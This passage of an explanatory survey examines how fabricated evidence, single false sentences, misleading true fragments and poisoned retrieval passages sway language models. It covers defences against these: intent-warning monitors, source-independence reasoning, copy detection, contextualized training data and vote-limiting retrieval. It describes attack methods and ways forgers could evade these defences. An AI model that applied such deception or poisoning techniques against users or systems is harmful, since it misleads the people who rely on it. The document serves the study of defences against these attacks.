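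Wan and colleagues asked two experts in misinformation detection to rate 200 pieces of the evidence without using outside sources. The mean score was 3.79 out of 5, and the experts judged 89.5 percent of the pieces credible. This supports the view that a well-made deception cannot be detected from its text, but less firmly than the percentage suggests. A piece counted as credible if it scored at least 3, which the instructions describe as "somewhat trustworthy but not fully convincing". When the team calculated the models' accuracy, however, they counted a rating of 3 as rejecting the claim. By that standard, GPT-5 rejected 95.3 percent of the hard claims when shown no evidence and 25.6 percent when shown evidence revised three times. The experts also rated the evidence rather than the claims, so their scores don't show how many of the claims they would have believed.

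A comparison with true claims backed by genuine evidence would help more, but the study doesn't report one. If GPT-5 gave such claims a mean of 4.8, then 3.91 would suggest that it had detected something wrong with the fabricated evidence, whereas a mean of 3.9 for both would indicate that it could not tell them apart. MisBelief shows that fabricated evidence raises belief a great deal, but not how far the models fall short in recognizing it.

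Wan and colleagues asked for practical advice on 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, and fabricated evidence changed 29 percent of GPT-5's answers. They had built the questions from cases in which the evidence had already misled GPT-5, so the figure measures how often a mistaken belief carried over into advice. The rate across all claims would be lower.

### A second model that looks for intent

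Even when evidence is hard to refute, a reader can still ask what it is for. Wan and colleagues base a remedy on this idea, called Deceptive Intent Shielding. Before a model reads the evidence, a second model reads it alongside the claim, explains how it might influence the public, and writes a warning for the first model if it finds an implicit purpose.

GPT-5's mean rating of the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote them, and to 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B did. Averaged over all the models tested, GPT-4.1's warnings lowered belief by 31.8 percent and Qwen's by 11.0 percent. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, which may have helped it recognize the pattern. Defenders rarely know which model a forger used, so the smaller reductions are a better guide to how well the method would work in practice.

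A more basic problem is that the instructions tell the second model to issue a warning if the evidence implies that the claim is true. Genuine evidence does that too, as when a gauge reading confirms a real flood. In a preliminary test, GPT-5 classified about 99 percent of the fabricated pieces as supporting their claims, and Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that models can identify deceptive intent. But they did not measure how often the method warns about genuine evidence, and a warning that made models distrust everything would have produced the same drop in belief.

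Their own example suggests that the warnings draw partly on factual knowledge. The false claim is that X-rays of a portrait revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie, the eighteenth-century claimant to the British throne, dressed as a woman. According to the warning, no credible scholarship supports this. A model can write that about a famous prince, but it would know much less about a gate at an obscure dam.

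### One official-sounding sentence

In medicine, a single false sentence was often enough to mislead models, without the carefully prepared support used in MisBelief. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false sentence favoring a wrong answer to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. Mean accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1 to 38.0 percent. The models abandoned 51.5 percent of the answers they had got right, and in most of these cases they switched to the answer the sentence favored.

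The apparent source of the sentence made a large difference. Some sentences were neutral statements, some expressed a patient's belief, and others imitated a clinical guideline, a discharge note or a hospital procedure. The official-sounding ones overturned 69.5 percent of correct answers. Among the types of falsehood, invented exceptions to a medical rule overturned the most correct answers, at 64.1 percent.

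In MisBelief, by contrast, the models gave unsupported claims low ratings, and casual comments supporting the claims barely changed those ratings. The difference in tasks explains much of this contrast. Wan and colleagues asked the models whether they believed a claim, which invites doubt. Zhou and colleagues asked a medical question and placed the false sentence beside it, as retrieval would, so nothing prompted the model to judge the sentence itself. A fake guideline also resembles MisBelief's revised evidence, which cited broadcasters and experts, more than its first drafts, which were closer to a stranger's remarks on social media. Both results are consistent with the idea that much of a false claim's influence comes from its apparent authority. Neither shows that a bare assertion works better than fabricated evidence, because Zhou and colleagues varied the kind of falsehood and its apparent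 source, not the amount of support behind it.

Some of the failures may come from flawed questions. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers checked a sample, and in 84.3 percent of their reviews they found that the original answer was still correct after the addition. Flawed questions are therefore too few to explain the whole 33-point fall.

In another version of the test, the models saw a true sentence supporting the correct answer and a false sentence supporting each wrong one. Accuracy was 70.5 percent, almost the same as without the added sentences, and the models abandoned 18.7 percent of their correct answers. The stronger commercial models abandoned less than 10 percent of theirs, but the rate reached 52.0 percent among the open and specialized medical models.

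This is the best evidence here against sweeping skepticism. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote both the true and the false sentences, so their style should have offered few clues. The models that chose well probably relied on what they knew about medicine. They would have had less to rely on in a subject they knew little about, and in a data void there may be no true sentence to compare with the false one.

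### Misleading with true statements

A passage can mislead a model without containing anything false. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a red herring. The added passage, typically about 37 words long, looked relevant but changed neither the answer nor the method. Each model attempted every version five times. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7 percent on the original problems, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

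Anyone who checked only that the models' explanations were complete and coherent would have missed the damage done by the red herring. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, adding the red herring lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9 to 45.9 percent, about as much as it lowered the share of correct answers. But 92.4 percent of responses still contained an explanation, compared with 93.2 percent without the red herring. The final answer followed from the written steps in 84.6 percent, compared with 85.9 percent, and repeated attempts agreed about as often as before.

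Because the added passages were irrelevant rather than false, the experiment measures distraction, not how often a lie succeeds. In MisBelief, a model might have responded sensibly to evidence it could not check, but that cannot explain the errors in this experiment. Every economics problem contained all the information needed to solve it, and the models still failed to set aside an irrelevant detail. A reader of the Tarnholt file has to set aside the reservoir table in the same way.

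True statements can also point toward a particular conclusion, which psychologists call paltering when people do it. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,090 rumors from six news events on Twitter. They had GPT-4.1-mini select accurate fragments and arrange them into short series of posts that suggested a rumor without presenting it as established fact. The tested model first summarized the posts without knowing the rumor, then judged whether they supported it.

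One series of posts about the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed a police officer at the scene as the attack began and later reported his death. The model identified him as the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the suggested rumor in more than 65 percent of runs. Acceptance stayed above 50 percent when Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of five runs, or had another model review the five reports together with the posts. This is another case of source dependence, because all five reports interpret the same posts.

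A model that accepts a rumor in this experiment is not necessarily wrong, because a rumor can turn out to be true. Some of the posts also came close to stating the rumor. For the Germanwings crash, they reported that radar contact was lost and gave a time of 9:39, which is only a small step from concluding that the plane disappeared from radar at 9:39. The results are better evidence that models fill gaps confidently than that they accept falsehoods at a particular rate.

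Checking each post for accuracy doesn't expose the deception, since every post would pass. Looking for the posts that influence a model most doesn't work either. Removing the most influential post weakened belief in the rumor more than removing one at random, but valid evidence produced similar patterns of influence when Hu and colleagues built artificial cases in which they knew the truth.

They had more success with a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim and flags the claim if none does. Its assessments improved the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. This result is more persuasive than the one for intent warnings because the test included claims that were not rumors, and a monitor that only made the models more distrustful would have lowered their accuracy on those claims.

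A deception built from true fragments survives fact-checking, but it leaves a gap in the argument that a reader, like the monitor, can find in the text. A forger can close the gap with a document that states the missing step, such as a fake police report on the order of the deaths. That document would get past the monitor, but it would contain a specific falsehood that outside records might contradict.

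### Whether better reasoning helps

In MisBelief, after three revisions, Qwen-turbo rated the false claims 23.1 percent higher with its reasoning mode on than with it off, even though reasoning might be expected to help a model resist bad evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they receive and favor coherence over outside knowledge. But good reasoning should also make a model respond more strongly to genuine evidence, and the two explanations are hard to separate without true claims for comparison. The finding also comes from only one model.

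On the economics exam, reasoning raised accuracy but did not clearly protect models from the red herring. With the red herring added, accuracy fell from 66.5 to 55.1 percent for models that reason by default and from 44.3 to 30.4 percent for models with no reasoning mode. The difference between these losses, 11.4 and 13.9 points, could be due to chance. Asking for an explanation helped about equally with and without the red herring. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while answers from reasoning models varied somewhat more.

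On medical questions, Zhou and colleagues found that extra reasoning effort protected some commercial models but not others. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its high reasoning setting answered 83.5 percent of the original questions correctly, but a single false sentence overturned 65.0 percent of those answers. GPT-5.4 on a medium setting answered 81.3 percent correctly and lost only 36.1 percent of those answers. Models with similar scores on a medical exam can therefore differ greatly in how easily a false sentence sways them.

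In the experiment with true fragments, the problem persisted even when prompts encouraged reasoning. In the study of sincere and insincere arguments, the models tended to call everything truthful, but when prompted to reason step by step, they tended to call too many arguments deceptive.

The models in these studies are all somewhat dated. The strongest in MisBelief was GPT-5, and GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 8B were already old when Wan and colleagues published. The medical and economics tests used newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the other, but companies have released stronger ones since. Greater knowledge should help newer models reject more false claims outright. It is less clear whether it also makes them harder to mislead about things they don't know. Among Akimitsu's 38 models, accuracy on the original problems had no correlation with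 how much the red herring lowered accuracy.

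## The view that claims must be judged by where they come from

A reader who cannot tell from a text whether it is true can still ask how the text came to exist. The statement "A newspaper reported that gate 3 jammed" can be true even if no gate jammed, because it is a claim about the newspaper rather than the dam. Some researchers want AI systems to record the newspaper's report as a fact and treat the jam as something to infer.

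How much a report should count depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The source's knowledge and motives both affect this ratio. An engineer who stood beside a dam's gate would rarely report a jam that did not happen, whereas a columnist who only read about it would be as likely to repeat a false story as a true one. Suppose the gate's manufacturer would deny a jam 95 times out of 100 when there was none, and 90 times out of 100 when there was one. Its denial would then be very weak evidence. An admission by the dam's operator would be much stronger evidence, because a company might hide most of its real failures but has little reason to confess to an imaginary one.

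These questions apply to each claim as well as to each author. Banchhor and colleagues, who repeated the bixonimania hoax in a medical journal, examined their 250 patients themselves but took the sentence about bixonimania from a preprint. Their article is a good source on the patients but no better than the preprint on bixonimania. A single rating for the whole article would misjudge one part or the other.

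### When more agreement means less confidence

Whether the sources are independent can matter more than how many there are. Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true before anyone reports it, which is odds of 1 to 9. An honest source reports it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so one report multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For three independent reports, Bayes' rule gives

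odds = (1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9,

a probability of 64/73, or about 88 percent. If two of the sources only copied the other one, as the newsletter in the Tarnholt file copied the article, the odds stay at 4/9, a probability of about 31 percent.

Now allow a 5 percent chance that one person planted all the reports and would have done so whatever the truth. Three matching reports can then come from the forger or from three honest sources:

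P(three reports | true) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.536

P(three reports | false) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.058

The first figure is about 9.3 times the second. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives 1.03, a probability of about 51 percent. For ten matching reports, the two figures are 0.152 and 0.050, a ratio of only about 3, which gives a probability of about 25 percent.

| Sources, all reporting the claim | Claim true, if all are honest and independent | Claim true, with a 5% chance of planting | Chance that one person planted them all |
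|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 27% | 17% |
| 3 | 88% | 51% | 47% |
| 5 | 99% | 44% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 25% | 83% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 12% | 98% |

Confidence falls because honest sources sometimes miss things. Even if the claim is true, ten honest sources would all report it only about 11 percent of the time, while a forger who controls all ten can make them agree every time. As matching reports accumulate, forgery becomes the better explanation. A forger would write the same reports whether or not the claim was true, so they provide no evidence about it, and its probability falls back toward the original 10 percent.

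If only nine of the ten sources report the claim, then under these assumptions nobody planted all ten reports, and the probability that the claim is true rises above 99.9 percent. A forger who understands this will also plant a dissenting report.

Better sources would help only up to a point. If honest sources always reported true claims and never false ones, unanimous reports would multiply the odds by 1/0.05 = 20, which gives a probability of 69 percent. No number of agreeing reports can raise the probability above that while a 5 percent chance remains that one person wrote them all. Raising it further requires evidence the forger could not have planted, such as the readings from the river gauge below the Tarnholt Dam.

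The 5 percent chance of planting is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance were 0.1 percent, ten matching reports would give a probability of about 92 percent. Choosing a sensible figure requires considering motive again, since fake restaurant reviews are cheap and profitable but few people gain from faking the year a bridge opened. The reader also needs to know how many sources were in a position to report. A search for the Tarnholt failure returns pages that mention it. It misses the local newspapers that covered the dam that month and mentioned no failure, even though each honest source's silence should divide the odds by four in this example.

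### Working out which sources are reliable

The example also treated each source's reliability as known, but in practice a reader has to estimate it, usually without a list of correct answers. TruthFinder, the algorithm that Yin, Han and Yu introduced in their 2007 paper on conflicting websites, gives a website a higher trust score the more likely its claims are to be true, and rates a claim as more likely to be true when trustworthy websites make it. Because each score depends on the other, the algorithm starts by giving every site the same trust score and rates the claims on that basis. It then uses those ratings to revise the trust scores, and repeats both steps until the scores barely change.

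A simplified version shows how this can break a tie. Sites A and B agree on the opening years of two bridges, and site C gives different years for both. Only A and C give a year for a third bridge, and they disagree. Each answer's score is its share of the total trust among the sites that gave a year for that bridge, and each site's trust is the average score of its answers. The sites start with equal trust, so the two answers for the third bridge score 50 percent each. But B agrees with A on the first two bridges, so A's trust becomes 61 percent and C's becomes 39 percent. A's year for the third bridge then scores 61 percent in the next round and 71 percent in the round after that.

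The same feedback can help a forger. If C's owner sets up two copies of the site, the three sites outvote A and B. After one round, C's trust is 65 percent and A's is 35 percent, and further rounds widen the gap.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, dealt with this by detecting copies and reducing the weight of their votes. Their method treats shared errors as much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because independent sites often agree on the right answer but rarely make the same mistake.

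Suppose every site gets 20 percent of its years wrong and its errors fall evenly over twenty wrong years. Two independent sites then give the same right year with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the same wrong year with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.002. Now suppose that one site copies 80 percent of its entries from the other and fills in the rest independently:

P(same right year | copying) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768

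P(same wrong year | copying) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.002 ≈ 0.160

If one site copies another, the two are 1.2 times as likely to give the same correct year as they would be if they worked independently, but about 80 times as likely to give the same wrong year. Two shared errors are more than 6,000 times as likely if one site copies.

To use this test, the software needs a rough estimate of which answers are wrong. It therefore estimates the true answers, the accuracy of each site and the copying between sites together, revising each in turn. If there are enough copies to outvote the other sites in the early rounds, the software may treat their shared errors as correct. Honest sites can also make the same mistake independently, for instance if a plaque on the bridge shows the year construction began. A forger can also disguise copies by adding a few different small mistakes to each one.

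*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, applied a similar idea to the whole web. Search engines had traditionally judged a site's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Dong and colleagues instead judged sources by whether the facts on them were correct. They estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages using a database of 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web. The software could misread a page, for example by recording the year a bridge was repainted as the year it opened, which would make an accurate site look careless. Their model therefore estimates extraction errors separately from errors on the page.

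All these methods need many claims from each source. The Tarnholt file has only five documents and one story, which is hardly enough to calculate a track record. A patient forger can also build a good track record on purpose. A site that copies a thousand correct facts and adds a single lie is more than 99.9 percent accurate, and the correct facts make the lie more believable, as the genuine reservoir table does in the Tarnholt file. A source's accuracy on routine matters is weak evidence of what it will do when it has a reason to lie.

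### Whether models allow for a speaker's motives

People often allow for a speaker's motives without calculation, as when they discount a salesman's praise for his own product. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether language models do the same. They compared the models' judgments with a mathematical account of how a rational listener should learn from someone who may have an interest in the outcome.

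In controlled experiments borrowed from cognitive science, the models discounted information from biased sources much as people do. With sponsored advertisements from the internet, their judgments followed the rational account much less closely, partly because other details distracted them from the speaker's incentives. Instructions that drew attention to intentions and incentives brought the judgments substantially closer to that account. The models evidently could allow for motives to some extent but did not reliably do so in realistic material.

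Planted documents are a harder test than advertisements, because a sponsored message usually reveals who benefits from it. The Tarnholt article would not mention that its author had bet on a fall in the operator's share price. A model that can discount a known motive still has to suspect one when the text gives no hint of it. It may also have to choose between several unfamiliar websites, which other experiments test directly.

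### Building the distinction into training data

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is planning a system called Scientist AI. The project is mainly an attempt to build an AI that makes predictions without acquiring goals of its own. But part of the design bears directly on planted documents, because LawZero proposes to train the model from the start to distinguish a claim from a report of that claim.

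*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines contextualization as converting all the training data into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something, with the place and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 meters per second squared. The record would state only that the society made this claim in 2025.

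A model trained only on such records might learn who says what without learning who is right. The design therefore includes latent variables, which here are statements whose truth nobody has directly observed. Whenever a source claims *x*, a component called the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations for the claim. Another component, the Predictor, assigns a probability to each explanation, and training adjusts these probabilities to account for the data as a whole. For example, the fact that a chemical is toxic can explain a laboratory report, a warning label and a hospital's records, whereas a model without that fact would have to account for each document separately.

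Users would then ask the Predictor whether a statement is true and get a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 a probability of 0.05. Training aims for the probability that Bayes' rule would give from broad initial assumptions and all the data. It also aims for calibration, so that statements rated 70 percent likely turn out true about 70 percent of the time.

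Bengio and colleagues add a requirement against unjustified confidence, which they call epistemic caution. For a chosen margin ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if its answer is above 1 − ρ/2 when the ideal Bayesian answer is below 1 − ρ, or if it makes the corresponding mistake near zero. With ρ = 0.1, for example, it fails if it gives a claim a probability above 95 percent when the ideal answer is below 90 percent. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, but they assume that the Predictor's answers converge on the ideal ones.

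*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, illustrates the advantage with a hypothetical in which someone floods the internet with text saying the Earth is flat. Each repetition would make an ordinary model more inclined to accept the claim. A model trained on contextualized data would instead learn more about the people making the claim, without necessarily changing its view of the Earth.

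But the flat Earth is an easy case because so many measurements contradict it. In a data void, nothing contradicts the claim, and "the claim is true" may explain very well why several sources agree. The design requires the Explainer to consider whether the claim is true, but not whether one person planted all the reports. If it never considers planting, ten matching reports will look almost conclusive, as they do in the second column of the table above. The Explainer can suggest other explanations, and training could favor forgery where it accounts for the data better. But Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to dominate because people's beliefs generally have causes in the world, which is a reasonable assumption about honest authors but not about forgers.

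Sorting the data is another weak point. The forged page from the Tarnholt maintenance log looks like a measurement. If the software files "gate 3 stood open for six hours" as a factual observation, the forgery enters the training data as fact, because the mathematical framework assumes that every such record is true. The rule that doubtful items count as communication acts would prevent this by recording only that a page under the operator's name gives six hours. But almost every measurement reaches a training corpus through a document that somebody wrote. Even for LawZero's example of a factual statement, the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, someone has to decide whose thermometer readings to accept. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that sorting may introduce rare errors, and recommend checking data quality and giving less confident answers where mistakes would be dangerous.

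They claim only partial protection against poisoning. A poisoned record shows that some source said something, but the claim itself still has to compete with other explanations. They do not rule out attacks that distort the training data as a whole or fool the sorting software, and their formal analysis excludes data that someone has selected to cause harm.

### What LawZero has built and tested

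By late 2026 the case for contextualization was still mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting process must achieve, but they give no finished algorithm and leave testing to future work. Their accuracy argument applies in the limit of infinite data and computing power. LawZero released the paper in July. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), described the paper as a formal case resting on assumptions and said the team was proposing experiments to test them.

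Some of those experiments would be fairly simple. Researchers could present the same claim in factual and reported form to check that the model treats "the Earth is flat" differently from "someone said the Earth is flat". They could translate or reword questions to see whether the answers stay consistent, or ask about subjects that appear in the training data almost entirely as reported claims. LawZero does not plan to build the Predictor from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that finetuning one on contextualized data could provide useful evidence.

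Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as underway, with tests of each component at increasing scale. LawZero's research page includes an experiment on whether language models notice disturbances to their own internal activity, but none on contextualization. The page is incomplete, however, since it also omits the July paper. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments have committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

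None of these publications measures whether a model trained on contextualized data resists a planted falsehood better than an ordinary model does. Experiments in which ordinary training documents attribute claims to sources offer some indirect evidence, but they do not test the Predictor's design.

### Mistaken, forged and missing reputations

Critics of judging claims by their sources point out that reputable sources make mistakes. *Cureus* published the bixonimania claim after peer review and took sixteen months to retract it. Such mistakes are a good reason not to treat reputation as a guarantee, but the method can work with fallible sources. The sources in the example above report one in five false claims, and three of them still raise a claim's probability from 10 to 88 percent if they are independent.

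Forged identities are a more serious problem, since text that only appeared to come from an authority easily swayed the models in the MisBelief and medical experiments. A system that gives weight to a famous name without checking it may be easier to deceive than one that ignores names. Defenders of the approach reply that readers can check the named organization's own records, which a forger doesn't control.

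Digital signatures can automate part of that check. The publisher keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the secret key and a document's exact contents to compute a signature, which anyone can verify with the public key. Changing a single digit in the document makes the verification fail. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard that uses signatures to attach a record of origin and editing to images and other files. If the Tarnholt operator signed every page of its maintenance log, the forger could not produce a page with a valid signature without stealing the operator's key.

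A signature proves that someone with the key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents are true. A dishonest operator could sign a false log, and the forger behind Dr. Solvik could create a key for her and sign the interview. Signing would still help, because it would stop the forger from passing off documents as the operator's and would tie each false document to a key that readers could distrust later. For now, most genuine text carries no signature, so the lack of one is weak evidence of forgery.

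New sources have no reputation to check. One common statistical method starts every source as if it had made one correct claim and one false one. A site with no record scores 1/2, a site with three correct claims out of three scores 4/5, and a site with 98 out of 98 scores 99/100. But if a forger can easily abandon a discredited name and start again, new names should score below 1/2, including those of honest newcomers. A local resident who saw that the Tarnholt gate was closed on 4 March might be the best witness available but still count for less than an established newspaper that repeated the false report. Her best chance of being believed is to offer something others can verify without trusting her, such as a photograph of the gate that matches the gauge readings for that day.

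## The view that systems should limit the influence of any one document

Some computer scientists try to design retrieval systems so that a few planted documents cannot decide the answer, because they assume that software will sometimes fail to recognize a forgery or trace its source. A bank follows the same principle when it requires two signatures on large payments. It doesn't need to know which of its employees is dishonest, because none of them can make such a payment alone.

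Ordinary retrieval gives no such assurance. The model reads all the retrieved passages together, so a single planted passage can change how the model treats the rest, for instance by claiming they are out of date.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defense of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.

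If a search returns ten passages, RobustRAG has the model answer the question ten times, each time from one passage alone. The model replies "I don't know" if that passage contains nothing relevant. Software then combines the answers under a rule that limits how much each can contribute. The MisBelief experiments suggest that a model will often accept a polished forgery, but under RobustRAG a single forged passage can corrupt only one of the ten answers.

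For multiple-choice questions, the software counts votes. Free text is harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. *SMSR* (2026), a study of poisoned memory in AI agents, describes how software that compares exact wording splits the votes for honest answers among their different wordings. A false answer repeated word for word can then win with fewer votes than the honest answers have together. Counting verdicts instead of wordings cut the attacker's success rate by a factor of about 2.5, but it was still 37.8 percent.

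Xiang and colleagues have two ways around this problem. In one, software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword, so a planted passage that repeats "Mount Fuji" a hundred times adds only one to the count. The software discards the rare keywords, and the model answers the question again from the rest, without seeing the passages. For short answers, a keyword normally has to appear in a fifth of the informative answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer, to be kept.

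The other way to limit a document's influence is to write a single answer word by word. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next word from each passage separately, and software adds up each word's probabilities. No probability can exceed 1, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. In longer texts, if the two highest totals are close, the software uses the word that the model would have chosen without any passages.

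### How many planted passages a vote can survive

Suppose six of the ten passages support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer, and three support neither. A forger who can replace two passages does the most damage by choosing two that support the right answer and making both support the wrong one. The right answer still wins the vote, 4 to 3. If the forger can replace three passages in this way, the wrong answer wins 4 to 3.

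More generally, let *s* be the number of votes for the right answer, *t* the number for the strongest wrong answer, and *r* the number of replaced passages. In the worst case, the right answer wins only if

s − r > t + r, which means s − t > 2r.

The lead must exceed twice the number of replaced passages, because each replacement can move a vote from one side to the other. The lead of 5 in the example is enough for two replacements (2 × 2 = 4) but not three (2 × 3 = 6). Even a unanimous vote of ten passages can withstand only four replacements, since five would produce a tie.

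Forgers who can only add pages to the web have less power. Their pages push the lowest-ranked passages out of the top ten and leave the others unchanged. Xiang and colleagues count the votes of the passages that would remain and require a lead larger than the number of planted passages. If the three uninformative passages in the example rank lowest, three planted pages displace them and the vote is 6 to 4. In tests with Mistral-7B, a small open model, the method guaranteed correct answers to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions against one added passage and 59 percent against one altered passage.

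### What the certificate guarantees

For each test question, Xiang and colleagues work out every answer the system could give if a deceiver planted up to a fixed number of passages. They certify the question if even the worst of these answers is correct. The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages say, even against an adaptive deceiver, as long as the number of planted passages stays within the limit.

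The keyword method shows how such a proof is possible. Suppose there is one planted passage, and the method keeps only keywords that appear in at least two answers. It will keep any keyword that two honest answers share and drop any that no honest answer contains, because the planted passage can add a keyword to only one answer. The forger can therefore affect only whether the method keeps keywords that appear in exactly one honest answer. Software tries every combination of those keywords and checks the model's final answer each time. If there are too many combinations to try, it treats the question as uncertified.

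With the keyword method and no attack, Mistral-7B correctly answered 71 percent of 100 questions about current events, using passages from Google Search. Xiang and colleagues could prove that 38 percent of the questions would still be answered correctly whatever a single planted passage said. The method may resist many attacks on the other questions, but this is not proven. When they planted a passage that repeated a false answer ten times, the undefended model's accuracy fell from 69 to 16 percent, and it gave the false answer to 80 percent of the questions. With the keyword method, 72 percent of the answers were correct and 15 percent contained the false answer. These figures may make the method look slightly better than it is, because a response counted as correct if it contained the right answer, even alongside a wrong one.

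Researchers can calculate a certificate only for test questions, not for answers in everyday use, because the calculation requires the honest passages and the correct answer. The method also assumes, but does not enforce, a limit on how many planted passages the search engine returns. That limit has to include honest articles that repeat the forgery, such as the newsletter in the Tarnholt file, because each of them also counts as a vote.

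### The cost when nothing is planted

A model that reads passages one at a time misses what it could have learned by reading them together. The keyword method did not lower Mistral-7B's accuracy on the current-events questions, but the word-by-word method lowered it from 69 to 62 percent. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 65.4 to 56.4 percent with the keyword method, and the score for its biographies fell from 76.6 to 59.4 out of 100. Having Mistral-7B read the passages in groups of three removed its 7-point loss. However, ten passages make only four groups, so one forgery can corrupt a quarter of the answers, and fewer questions qualify for a certificate. In timing tests, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

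In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on RobustRAG, tried to recover the lost accuracy. Their method still produces one answer per passage, but a second model then flags pairs of answers that contradict each other. Software selects the largest set of passages whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked passages. The first model then reads that set together.

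The table gives their results without any attack, using ten passages per question. The figures for factual questions are the percentage answered correctly, and those for biographies are scores out of 100 from GPT-4o.

| Model | Task | No defense | RobustRAG (keywords) | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Factual questions | 56.2 | 46.4 | 60.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Biographies | 72.9 | 58.6 | 73.5 |
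| Llama 3.2 3B | Factual questions | 58.4 | 51.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Biographies | 72.6 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Factual questions | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Biographies | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |

ReliabilityRAG never lost a full point here, while RobustRAG lost between 6 and 20. However, ReliabilityRAG's guarantee has more conditions. If at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the contradiction detector rarely errs, the chance of keeping a planted passage shrinks toward zero as the number of passages grows. With a perfect detector, the method would tolerate any number of planted passages below half. But a planted passage that adds a false detail without contradicting the others would stay in the set.

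For larger searches, Shen and colleagues repeatedly sample small groups from 50 passages, favoring high-ranked ones, and compare the resulting answers. They report decent accuracy with up to 40 percent of the passages planted, but the planted passages were the lowest-ranked ones. Under the default weights, the bottom 20 passages make up less than 4 percent of those sampled, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would handle a forger whose passages reach the top of the rankings.

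A defense can also look strong because the system refuses to answer, so an attack success rate means little without the share of questions answered. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis about a system that answers questions on building rules, counted every refusal as a failed attack, as is usual. With all the defenses on, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only 20 percent of the questions and got 16.7 percent right. With only the retrieval-stage defenses on, 2.3 percent of attacks succeeded, and the system answered every question and got 85.7 percent right. Used alone, the answering-stage defense lowered accuracy on clean data by 58 to 74 points.

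### Debate between documents

Counting votes can discard correct answers that few documents support. Most pages about Michael Jordan give 1963 as his year of birth, because they describe the basketball player. A page about the professor Michael I. Jordan gives 1956, which is also right.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use this example to introduce MADAM-RAG, a system that replaces the vote with a debate. Each agent, a separate copy of the model, answers from one document. Another copy, the judge, compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons. Each agent then reads the summary and keeps or revises its answer. The debate ends after three rounds, or sooner if no agent changes its answer.

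On questions with one right answer and conflicting documents, Llama 3.3 70B scored 26.7 percent without the documents and barely more, 27.3 percent, when it read them together. Debate raised its accuracy to 43.1 percent. Much of the gain came from the judge, which improved accuracy by 19 points, compared with 5.3 from the extra rounds of debate.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a harder test of 500 questions that mixes ambiguous names, false documents and irrelevant ones. A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and nothing false. On this test, debate raised Llama's score only from 32.6 to 34.4 percent, and no other model they tested did better.

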